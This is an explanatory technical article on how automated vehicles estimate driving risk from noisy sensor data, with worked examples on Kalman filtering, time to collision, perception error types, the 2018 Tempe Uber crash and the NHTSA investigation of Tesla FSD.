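# Estimating the risk of automated driving when sensors err and hazards change over time

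## What is driving risk, and what must a vehicle know to estimate it?

Driving risk is the expected harm from driving, which combines the probability of each possible crash with the damage it would do. Human drivers judge this risk by feel, but an automated vehicle has to compute it from measurements that are late, noisy and incomplete. Engineers call the vehicle whose risk they are estimating the ego vehicle, and the hardware and software that drive it the automated driving system.

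Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 54 km/h (15 m/s) along a suburban road in the rain. About thirty metres ahead, another car is travelling at 36 km/h (10 m/s), and a van at the kerb hides a pedestrian crossing. Nothing has gone wrong and probably nothing will, but the risk is still above zero. Its size depends on facts that the ego vehicle can only partly measure.

### From sensing to action

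Most automated vehicles work in three steps, which *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calls perceive, plan and act. Perception software turns sensor signals into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. Planning uses that list to choose the next manoeuvre, and acting carries it out through the steering, brakes and motor. Errors in one step affect the steps after it. If perception places a slower car ahead ten metres too far away, the vehicle will brake late even if the planner works correctly.

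The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, makes a similar distinction. It separates tactical functions, which work over seconds (such as choosing a lane), from operational functions, which work over milliseconds (such as making small steering corrections). An amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), dropped the time scales and explicitly included perception of the surroundings among the tactical functions.

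The same law ties every approval to an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. The manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries, and the vehicle must recognise them while driving, including limits on rain, fog, light and lane markings. The vehicle must therefore also measure the rain, because it has to bring itself to a safe stop if the rain grows heavier than the ODD allows.

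Automated vehicles measure their surroundings mainly with cameras, lidar and radar. A camera records light in enough detail to tell a van from a car or pick out a brake light. Its image doesn't include distance, so software has to work that out from geometry, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their return (some designs measure a frequency shift instead) to produce a precise three-dimensional cloud of points. Rain and fog scatter the pulses, and absorbent surfaces reflect little light back. Radar transmits millimetre-wave radio signals and measures range, speed and angle from the echoes. Darkness barely affects radar and rain affects it only slightly, but its picture is coarse, and an echo that bounces off a second surface can produce a ghost object, a detection where nothing is present.

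Two recent reviews grade how well sensors work in bad weather, and they differ on lidar. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates lidar medium in rain and poor in fog. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives it a single rating of poor for rain, fog, snow and dust combined. These grades are qualitative, so the difference may come mostly from the choice of categories.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
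|---|---|---|---|
| Measures directly | Light and colour by direction | Distance, point by point | Distance, speed and angle |
| Weak on | Distance | Fine visual detail such as colour | Shape and object type |
| Rain, per *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* | Poor | Medium | High |
| Bad weather, per *All You Need for Object Detection* | Poor | Poor | Very good |

In the scene, radar measures the slower car's distance and speed most reliably, and only the camera can detect its brake lights. None of the sensors can detect objects through the van.

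### From measurements to a state estimate

A single radar echo or camera frame gives little to base a decision on, so perception includes a tracker, which keeps a record of each object and corrects it with every new measurement. The classic tracker is the Kalman filter. For each quantity, such as the gap to the slower car, it stores a best guess and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that guess. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the quantity, which for the gap are metres.

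The filter repeats two steps. First it predicts: it moves the old guess forward in time, for instance by assuming constant speed, and enlarges the variance, because the other driver may have braked or accelerated in the meantime. Then it takes in a new measurement and shifts the guess part of the way towards it. The size of the shift depends on a fraction called the gain:

gain = predicted variance ÷ (predicted variance + measurement variance)

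new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance

Suppose the filter predicts a gap of 28 m with a standard deviation of 2 m (variance 4), and the radar then measures 30.5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m (variance 1). The gain is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 30 m. Its variance is 0.8, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.9 m, lower than that of either the prediction or the radar alone. If the camera then measures 34 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, the gain is only about 0.05 and the estimate moves by about 20 cm. A full filter handles position and speed together, so a series of position measurements also improves the speed estimate. The filter's output, called the state estimate, is the best guess of where an object is and how it moves, with a stated uncertainty.

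Czarnecki and Salay (2019) argue in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* that engineers should treat all perception this way, as measurement with uncertainty, including judgements such as whether a pedestrian is standing still. They base this on the international guide to measurement practice, which avoids treating accuracy as a number because nobody knows the true value. The guide also requires an account of systematic errors, which can make the arithmetic above misleading. If the radar always overstates the gap by a metre, the filter's variance will shrink with each echo while its estimate settles on the wrong gap.

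### Risk, severity and time to collision

The standard technical definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, but definitions of harm vary. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics, counts only injury to people, while a more general ISO guide includes property and the environment (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023, *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*). Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, would extend harm to violations of values such as mobility or legality. Physical harm alone is already hard to estimate on board a moving car.

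To get a single number, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity. When only a few distinct crashes are possible, that is a sum:

risk = probability of crash A × severity of A + probability of crash B × severity of B + …

Risk depends on both probability and severity, so a less likely crash can contribute more to it. As an invented example, suppose the ego vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bumping the slower car, with a severity of 1 on some scale, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone who steps out from behind the van, with a severity of 50. The pedestrian collision is a tenth as likely as the bump, but it contributes 0.005 to the risk, while the bump contributes 0.001.

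Estimating risk also requires a model of severity. ISO 26262 sorts severity into four classes, from no injury (S0) to fatal (S3). Tolksdorf and colleagues instead use a continuous measure based on kinetic energy, which depends on the speeds and masses of both vehicles, and multiply it by a weight that depends on which parts of the vehicles collide. The weight is highest when the front of one vehicle strikes the side of the other. This ordering is sensible, but the weights are a design choice, and different weights would give a different risk for the same scene.

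Much of the field relies on a simpler quantity, time to collision (TTC), which is the gap to an object divided by the closing speed. In the scene the gap is 30 m and the closing speed is 15 − 10 = 5 m/s, so the TTC is 6 seconds. Regulators like TTC because anyone can check it. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires most driverless vehicles to avoid hitting a car that cuts in if the TTC at that moment is above a threshold and the other car was visible shortly beforehand. The threshold is 0.71 seconds at a closing speed of 20 km/h and 1.64 seconds at 60 km/h.

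TTC does not measure risk, though, because it includes neither the severity nor the probability of a collision. A gap of 150 m closing at 25 m/s also gives a TTC of 6 seconds, but with 25 times the kinetic energy. Eggert and Puphal (2023), in *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support*, object that plain TTC treats the collision as certain and applies only to vehicles in line with each other, so it cannot grade a near miss. The vehicle also cannot compute a TTC for the pedestrian behind the van, because it has not detected the pedestrian.

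### Hazards, errors and crashes

A risk estimate has to distinguish hazards, sensing errors and crashes, which are easily confused. A hazard is a temporary condition on or around the road that can lead to a crash, such as the slower car braking hard. A sensing error is a difference between the perception system's output and what is there. A crash is the collision itself.

Safety standards use the word hazard more narrowly than everyday speech does. ISO 21448, which covers systems that behave dangerously even when they work as built, ties the word to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle itself. Putze and colleagues found that the standard never defines hazardous behaviour, and that the obvious way to define it would make the standard's definitions circular. The everyday sense suits this subject better because it includes dangers that the ego vehicle did nothing to create.

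Nolte and colleagues use the example of a pedestrian to explain how harm occurs. The potential to hit a pedestrian is always present in traffic. It becomes a hazardous event only when the vehicle does something wrong, such as failing to slow down, while a pedestrian is nearby. Even then, harm follows only if nobody controls the situation. The probability of harm thus depends on how often such failures occur, how much time the vehicle spends in situations where they could cause harm, and how often someone or something prevents it.

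Most sensing errors do not lead to a collision. If perception mistakes spray in the next lane for an object, the planner may not need to react. If perception loses the slower car for one frame with six seconds to spare, the tracker carries the old estimate forward until the car reappears. Oboril and colleagues call an error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision, and even a safety-relevant error can cause a collision only in a dangerous situation. Failing to detect a car ahead does no harm if that car is pulling away.

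Most hazards also pass without a crash. For example, when the slower car brakes, the ego vehicle detects this and brakes as well. But a crash can happen without a sensing error, since a child may run out from behind the van too late for the vehicle to stop. Dangerous situations can also be common. Oboril and colleagues cite an analysis of highway driving in which vehicles spent about 45% of their time in situations where underestimating the danger, for instance by missing an object, could matter. On such a road, vehicles avoid crashes mainly because sensing errors are few and short.

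### Two uses of a risk estimate

The ego vehicle's planner needs a risk estimate many times a second to decide whether to hold speed, ease off or brake. It can compute the risk of each option and choose the one with the lowest, or rule out any option above a limit. Tolksdorf and colleagues built their method for this purpose, and they deliberately let it overestimate the chance of collision, since an underestimate could lead to a crash. A uniform overestimate has little effect on the ranking of manoeuvres, because doubling every option's risk, for example, leaves their order unchanged.

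A manufacturer or regulator instead asks whether the system does little enough harm to be on the road, over thousands or millions of hours in all the weather and traffic the ODD allows. The absolute figure matters here, because a method that doubles every risk could fail a system that deserves to pass. The figures are also very small. Oboril and colleagues put severe accidents among human drivers at one per 100,000 hours and suggest that automated vehicles aim for one collision per million or ten million hours. A million hours is about 114 years of continuous driving. The European Commission's 2022 regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours, or about 3 in 100 billion per second if spread evenly. Almost every second of driving is safer than this average, because a few far more dangerous seconds raise it.

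The law calls the threshold "unreasonable risk". Nolte and colleagues observe that the European and UN rules they reviewed define what makes a risk unreasonable but don't define risk itself. Regulators use human driving as the benchmark, but the standard varies. The 2022 regulation compares the system with a manually driven vehicle in similar service. The first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The global standard is stricter if the 2022 comparison is based on ordinary accident figures, because those include drunk and tired drivers. Part of the global package is not yet binding. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, countries in the UN's vehicle-approval agreement have six months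 to object to the draft regulation, which fails if more than a fifth of them do.

### What the vehicle does not know

Both uses run into the same gaps in knowledge, and the scene contains five of them.

The present positions and speeds are the best understood, since the tracker attaches a variance to each. Even here, Tolksdorf and colleagues simplify by assuming that the ego vehicle knows its own motion exactly, which is a fair approximation in good conditions but a worse one when the wheels slip.

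Future motion is harder to estimate. The slower car's driver may be looking for a parking space or about to turn, and no sensor measures intentions. If the car starts braking at a gentle 2 m/s², after three seconds it is 9 m behind where it would have been at constant speed. Eggert and Puphal stress that uncertainty from sensors, drivers and the way a scene unfolds grows with time, so a forecast for five seconds ahead is much less certain than one for half a second.

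The vehicle must also account for what its sensors cannot see, such as a person behind the van. If the object list shows nobody there, the crossing may be empty or someone may be hidden, and more measurements from the same spot do not settle which. European law allows for this. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the 2022 regulation requires a driverless vehicle to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. If a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction, the vehicle need only cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h, though the regulation also calls for anticipatory driving where people may be hidden.

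Road grip limits how hard a vehicle can brake. Suppose someone steps out 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle. If the vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², as the regulation assumes, and the brakes take as long to respond as the regulation allows, it hits that person at about 20 km/h. If the road is wet and permits only 4 m/s², it hits them at about 35 km/h, with three times the energy. The ego vehicle can usually measure grip only by using it, for example when braking. The regulation lists conditions that a vehicle must recognise, including rain and snow but not grip.

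The last unknown is the condition of the sensors. Possenti and colleagues trace sensor faults to hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. For example, a laser can lose power, or a radar can drift out of calibration as it warms up. Combining several sensors helps, but they note that it can also mask a degraded sensor and leave it unidentified. A weakened lidar still produces a point cloud, but a sparser one, and a tracker that still uses the old measurement variance will give those points too much weight.

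## How do sensors and perception software err, and which errors are dangerous?

A weakened lidar is one of many things that can make the object list differ from what is on the road. The danger of such an error often depends less on its size than on how long it lasts and what the object is doing.

### Kinds of error

*Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) treats the object list as the true scene plus an error and sorts errors into four kinds. Perception can miss a real object (a missed detection), report an object that is not there (a false alarm), give an object the wrong type, or get a quantity such as its position or size wrong. On the rainy street, perception might lose the slower car in spray, report a nonexistent car because of a stray radar echo, or mistake a person beside the van for a signpost. A wrong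 type matters mainly because planners use an object's type to predict its motion, so a planner would not expect a person mistaken for a signpost to move.

More data reduces some errors in measured quantities but not others. Random noise changes from frame to frame, so averaging reduces it. If the distance error of each radar echo has a standard deviation of 1 m, averaging ten independent echoes reduces that to about 0.3 m. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias. Delay acts like a bias that grows with closing speed. If the object list is 0.3 seconds old and the gap to a slower car is closing at 5 m/s, the car is 1.5 m closer than the list shows. At 25 m/s, it is 7.5 m closer. Software can correct for a known delay, but only by assuming how the object moved in the meantime.

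Several frames can also share an error. A drop of water on the lens blurs every image until something removes it, so ten images contain much less than ten images' worth of information. If each measurement has variance σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of n measurements has

variance = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

If the errors in any two echoes have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging ten echoes reduces the standard deviation from 1 m to only 0.74 m, and averaging a million reduces it to only 0.71 m. A filter that assumes independent errors will therefore greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its estimate.

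Errors that several sensors share are worse, because one sensor can't then catch what another misses. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 object in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same object 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that thick fog is present 1% of the time and makes each sensor independently miss half of all objects, while the overall miss rates stay at 1 in 100. Both sensors then miss the same object about 1 time in 400. Testing each sensor alone would show the same miss rate in both cases.

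### Random and systematic uncertainty

Engineers usually grade perception software by running it on labelled test images and counting the correct answers. Czarnecki and Salay regard that score as only one piece of evidence about how uncertain perception will be on the road. They want engineers to account for both random noise and systematic bias. Engineers can correct a bias once they find it, but they can't be certain the correction is right.

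Perception software may give a probability for each possible answer, for example an 80% chance that a pedestrian is standing still and a 20% chance that they are walking. If it gives only one answer, engineers have to use test results to work out how far to trust it. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the fact in question. More is acceptable about slight roughness in the road surface, which affects only comfort, than about a large pothole, which affects safety.

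Czarnecki and Salay trace uncertainty in machine-learned perception to seven sources. Four arise during development: the definition of an object may be vague, the training scenes may leave out situations that occur on the road, the people who label the images may disagree, and nobody knows exactly what the trained model has learned. These can combine, for example, when someone is pushing a bicycle. If the definition does not settle whether that person counts as a pedestrian or a cyclist, labelers will disagree, and the model will learn an unstable boundary between the two. It will then tend to make the same mistake in frame after frame, so the error is systematic even though it may look like random flicker.

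The other three sources arise during the drive. The scene may hide or blur the object, the sensors have limited range and resolution, and conditions may differ from those in training, for instance because a camera has shifted on its mount. Czarnecki and Salay want vehicles in service to keep assessing these three sources and the model's own uncertainty. Their position paper reports no measurements and gives no method for combining the seven sources into one figure. Its practical use is as a checklist, and it explains why a model can score well in tests but perform poorly in fog.

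### Long gaps and short gaps

Test scores usually count errors without regard to when they occur. Suppose perception runs at ten frames per second and misses the slower car in 10 frames out of 100. The detection rate is 90% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

The difference appears if the slower car brakes. Assume that neither vehicle can brake harder than 4 m/s² on the wet road, the gap is 30 m when the slower car starts to brake fully, and the ego vehicle has no other delays. If the misses are scattered, the worst case is a miss just as the slower car starts to brake. The tracker then extrapolates the car's position at its old speed for a tenth of a second, which puts the estimated position off by 2 cm. The ego vehicle has to brake at about 2.7 m/s² to stop in time, hardly more than if it had missed nothing.

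If the ten misses are consecutive and start at that same moment, the tracker's position estimate is off by 2 m after one second, and its speed estimate by 4 m/s. The ego vehicle has travelled 15 m without braking. It now needs to brake at 4.1 m/s², slightly more than the road allows, so it hits the car at about 8 km/h. A run of misses ten times as long produces a position error a hundred times as large, because the distance lost to braking grows with the square of time. Many trackers also delete an object after a set number of missed frames, and the planner then treats the lane as empty.

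To find out which errors cause collisions, Piazzoni and colleagues replaced the sensors and perception software of a simulated vehicle with a perception error model. The model takes the true list of objects from the simulator, corrupts it in a chosen way and passes it to the planner. In principle the errors can vary with time, with the zone around the vehicle and with conditions such as fog, but the experiments concentrated on variation over time. The team used the planner from Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

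In the first scenario, the vehicle came up behind a car and followed it to a red light. A Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present one, decided when the car vanished from the object list. The chain has two states, detected and missed. If "loss" is the chance per frame that a detected car drops out, and "recovery" is the chance per frame that a missed car reappears, then

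long-run detection rate = recovery ÷ (recovery + loss)

average gap in frames = 1 ÷ recovery

Two systems can have the same detection rate but gaps in detection of very different lengths. If the probability of loss is 0.1 per frame and the probability of recovery is 0.9, the system detects the car ahead in 90% of frames and the average gap lasts 1.1 frames. If the probabilities are about 0.011 and 0.1, the detection rate is still 90%, but the average gap lasts ten frames. At ten frames per second, the first system misses the car ahead for at least a second about once in 35 years of continuous driving behind it, and the second does so about every 26 seconds.

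In the simulations, collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further benefit. The length of the gaps in detection had a much stronger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the vehicle could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough. The 75% figure comes from simulating one planner at a few speeds, so it does not carry over to other vehicles. The effect of gap length should be more general because it follows from the physics of braking.

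Piazzoni and colleagues also added noise of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees of angle to the perceived position of a pedestrian crossing the road, which hardly changed the clearance. When the pedestrian stood still in the road, the vehicle failed even with perfect perception, so the fault lay in the planner and that test could not show the effect of noise.

In a further experiment, designed to reproduce a real crash, Piazzoni and colleagues found an exception to the rule that short gaps do little harm. Perception detected the crossing pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes lost the connection to earlier frames and treated her as a new object. A tracker that calculates speed from positions needs at least two linked ones. As the probability of losing the track approached one half, the planner could no longer predict where the pedestrian was going and did not brake. The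 rule held behind another car because that car was already in the vehicle's path. A crossing pedestrian enters the path late, so the planner needs her speed to predict where she is going.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 72 km/h with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

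| Seconds before impact | Type assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
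| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

The sensors detected the woman early, and the system reported no sensor fault during the trip. The trouble came from a software rule that stopped the system from using an object's tracking history to predict its path whenever perception changed the object's type. Each time the system reclassified the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, it predicted her path as if it had just detected her. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary, and when it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough to predict movement, it expected her to travel along the lane. It never identified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would have needed a continuous record of her movement to predict her path, because it assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from a crossing.

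The recorded speeds show roughly how this increased the braking needed to stop in time. At the first detection, the SUV was about 110 m away and could have stopped with steady braking at 1.8 m/s². When perception first classed her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, it needed about 4 m/s². When the system recognised the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it needed about 8.4 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed it to use.

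The system then suppressed emergency braking for another second. Uber had programmed this delay to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the SUV began to slow gradually and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit the woman at 63 km/h.

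The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. Perception errors alone therefore don't explain the death, but they used up more than four seconds in which mild or moderate braking would have been enough. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when that can only reduce the impact.

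### Degraded vision that goes unnoticed

In Tempe, the sensors worked but the software misused their data. A system is also dangerous if it keeps driving normally when a sensor can no longer detect its surroundings properly. This second danger is the subject of a US investigation into Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises.

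The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars, according to its opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver.

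By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the monitor failed to recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the monitor, and its own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

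On this evidence, the system usually did not detect its degraded vision in time to help. There is too little data to estimate how often that happens or to compare the rate with human drivers', because nine crashes are few for a fleet of this size and nobody has published how far these cars drive in glare or fog. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have caused under-reporting. The agency was examining six more crashes for a possible link, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

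In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it studies a suspected defect in depth, and extended it to about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's latest step on record is a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with a reply due by 12 August. The agency asks how long the monitor takes to recognise poor visibility and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and it requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

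In the letter, NHTSA asks what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Uber had faced the same trade-off, which exists in any detector with an adjustable threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but adds missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse.

On the day of that letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). A false alarm typically causes unexpected braking. The two decisions fit the common view that false alarms are less dangerous than missed detections, although a car that brakes hard for no reason can still cause a crash behind it.

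### Ranking errors by danger

Developers cannot wait for crashes to find out which errors matter. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rank errors by the effort that each would demand of the vehicle. They start from the steady braking needed to match an object's speed just before reaching it:

required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (gap − closing speed × reaction time))

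Assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the automated car needs to brake at only 0.4 m/s² to avoid hitting the slower car on the rainy street if it detects that car at a gap of 30 m. If perception misses the slower car until the gap is 10 m, the required braking rises to 1.5 m/s², and at 5 m it is 3.6 m/s².

For false alarms and missed objects, Kaul and colleagues summarise this quantity in different ways:

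false speed reduction = duration of the false alarm × average required braking

maximum deceleration rate = highest required braking in any frame where perception missed the object

The first measure is a speed, in m/s, that increases the longer a phantom object persists. The second is the value at the worst moment of a miss. Its full version also includes the missed object's acceleration, so a braking car scores higher than one at constant speed.

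Kaul and colleagues applied both metrics to recorded drives from two public datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which people have labelled the true objects. They compared three perception systems. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. The results below are for cars in nuScenes, with each object counted once however many frames the error lasted.

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
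|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom cars | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total false speed reduction (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Total maximum deceleration rate (m/s²) | 7,550 | 8,247 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer or required harder braking, so the total false speed reduction was 50% higher. BEVFusion had far fewer phantoms than either but did worst on missed cars. Which system is best therefore depends on how heavily a missed car is weighted relative to a phantom, which the metrics don't specify. The ranking also varies by dataset, since AB3DMOT and CenterPoint swapped places on false speed reduction in Argoverse 2. All three systems ran at the same confidence threshold, but this doesn't give them the same balance between misses and false alarms.

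Across both datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical error. The new metrics also identified cases that time to collision (TTC) does not. Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking above 3 m/s², 32% had a TTC above 4 seconds, which most schemes would class as safe.

Many of those cases may have been safe, however. The method scores any object that could conceivably reach the vehicle within five seconds, and it does not account for lanes or road edges. Around 90% of the missed cars in nuScenes that it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m. A stricter test that uses one predicted path per vehicle kept only 2% of the missed objects and 1% of the phantoms, but it could exclude a car that is about to swerve.

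A third metric, the sideways acceleration needed to avoid a collision by steering, helps assess such cases. In one recording, perception missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for 38 frames. The required braking reached the scale's maximum of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the collision if the next lane was free.

Another weakness of false speed reduction is that the vehicle in a recording does not respond to the phantom, so the required braking keeps adding up long after a real vehicle would have slowed down. The worst phantom in nuScenes scored 200 m/s (720 km/h), more speed than any car could lose. The metric is therefore useful for ranking phantoms but not for predicting lost speed. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find errors that deserve a closer look, and advise against using them to certify a vehicle.

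Once developers can score the danger of an error, they can use the score in training as well as in testing. Ordinary training penalises an error by its size, so a one-metre mistake about a distant parked car costs as much as a one-metre mistake about a car just ahead. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, added a second penalty for the effect of each error on the risk of collision:

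training penalty = size of error + weight × risk caused by the error

One study estimated the risk of a perception error from how the whole system would behave afterward, including the controller's later chances to correct the error. It also generated extra training examples for the situations in which errors were most dangerous. In simulated tests of a camera system that helps aircraft detect and avoid each other, the two changes together cut collision risk by 37% compared with ordinary training.

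Roads are a harder setting, with many more objects and much less space between them, so the 37% may not hold for cars. The method also ties perception to a particular controller. An error that barely affects one planner may cause another to brake too late, so a manufacturer that changes its planner would have to estimate the risks again and retrain.

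## How does measurement error distort the collision risk calculated at one moment?

Collision risk is calculated from a state estimate that contains errors, whether developers use the risk to train perception or a planner uses it to choose a manoeuvre. The resulting error in the risk is not proportional to the measurement error. A speed error of 1 m/s may change the result by a fifth or make it meaningless, depending on how fast the gap is closing, and a large enough position error can even lower the calculated risk.

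### Errors in time to collision

A small error in the gap or the closing speed changes time to collision (TTC) as follows:

relative change in TTC ≈ (change in gap ÷ gap) − (change in closing speed ÷ closing speed)

If perception overstates the gap by 5%, TTC comes out 5% too long. If it overstates the closing speed by 5%, TTC comes out about 5% too short. The vehicle does not know its actual errors, only their standard deviations. When the two errors are independent, their variances add, so

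relative error of TTC = √((gap error ÷ gap)² + (speed error ÷ closing speed)²)

where each error is now a standard deviation. This is a first-order rule, which means that it treats the curve relating TTC to closing speed as a straight line over the range of the error. It also needs an extra term if the tracker works out speed from successive positions, because the same noise then enters both quantities.

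On the rainy street, the slower car is 30 m ahead and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. Suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 m for the gap and 1 m/s for the closing speed. The relative errors are 1.7% and 20%, which combine to 20.1%, so TTC is 6 seconds plus or minus about 1.2 seconds. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the speed measurement. Measuring the gap perfectly would still leave an uncertainty of about 1.2 seconds, while halving the speed error would reduce it to about 0.6 seconds. A radar that measures speed directly therefore improves the TTC estimate much more than a lidar that measures only distance.

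Now suppose the gap is closing at only 2 m/s. TTC is 15 seconds, and the rule gives an error of about 7.5 seconds, which suggests a range from 7.5 to 22.5 seconds. But TTC is 10 seconds if the closing speed is one standard deviation higher, at 3 m/s, and 30 seconds if it is one standard deviation lower, at 1 m/s. There is also a 2% chance that the gap isn't closing at all, in which case there is no TTC. The rule fails here because the straight line it relies on no longer resembles the curve. Engineers can avoid much of the trouble by working with the inverse, closing speed divided by gap. In this example the inverse is 0.067 per second plus or minus 0.033, and it passes smoothly through zero when the cars stop closing.

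The effect of an error also depends on how the vehicle uses the measured TTC. Suppose it warns whenever the measured TTC is below a threshold. With a true TTC of 6 seconds and the errors above, a 4-second threshold gives a needless warning in about 0.7% of independent measurements, and a 5-second threshold does so in 16%.

*Sensitivity of Automated Vehicle Operational Safety Assessment (OSA) Metrics* (Kidambi, Wishart and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in a wider family of measures, which check whether a vehicle keeps a minimum safe distance. The study examined one car following another and varied both the measured motion and the vehicle-specific parameters that an outside observer has to assume. Errors mattered most when vehicles were close to a threshold or in congested traffic. The TTC rule may explain the effect of congestion. If a car in a queue is 5 m behind another and closing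 at 1 m/s, the TTC is 5 seconds. Overestimating the closing speed by 1 m/s cuts the TTC to 2.5 seconds, and underestimating it by 1 m/s makes the car appear not to be closing at all. A companion paper, *The Effects of Measurement Uncertainty and Error on Operational Safety Assessment* (Kidambi, Wishart and colleagues, 2022), used the driving simulator CARLA and again found the greatest sensitivity near thresholds, where errors produce both false and missed violations.

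### From an uncertain position to a probability

TTC is based on a single predicted future, whereas a collision probability accounts for every place the other vehicle might be. At a chosen instant, the state estimate gives a probability distribution over that vehicle's position and heading. The collision probability is the integral of this distribution over all combinations of position and heading at which the vehicle's outline would overlap the ego vehicle's. Speed does not affect whether two outlines overlap at given positions and headings, but it helps determine where the vehicles will be.

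The integral has no simple formula for two rotated rectangles, so engineers often use Monte Carlo sampling. The computer draws thousands of positions and headings from the distribution, checks each for overlap and reports the share that collide. If the true probability is p and there are N samples, the standard deviation of the result is

sampling error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

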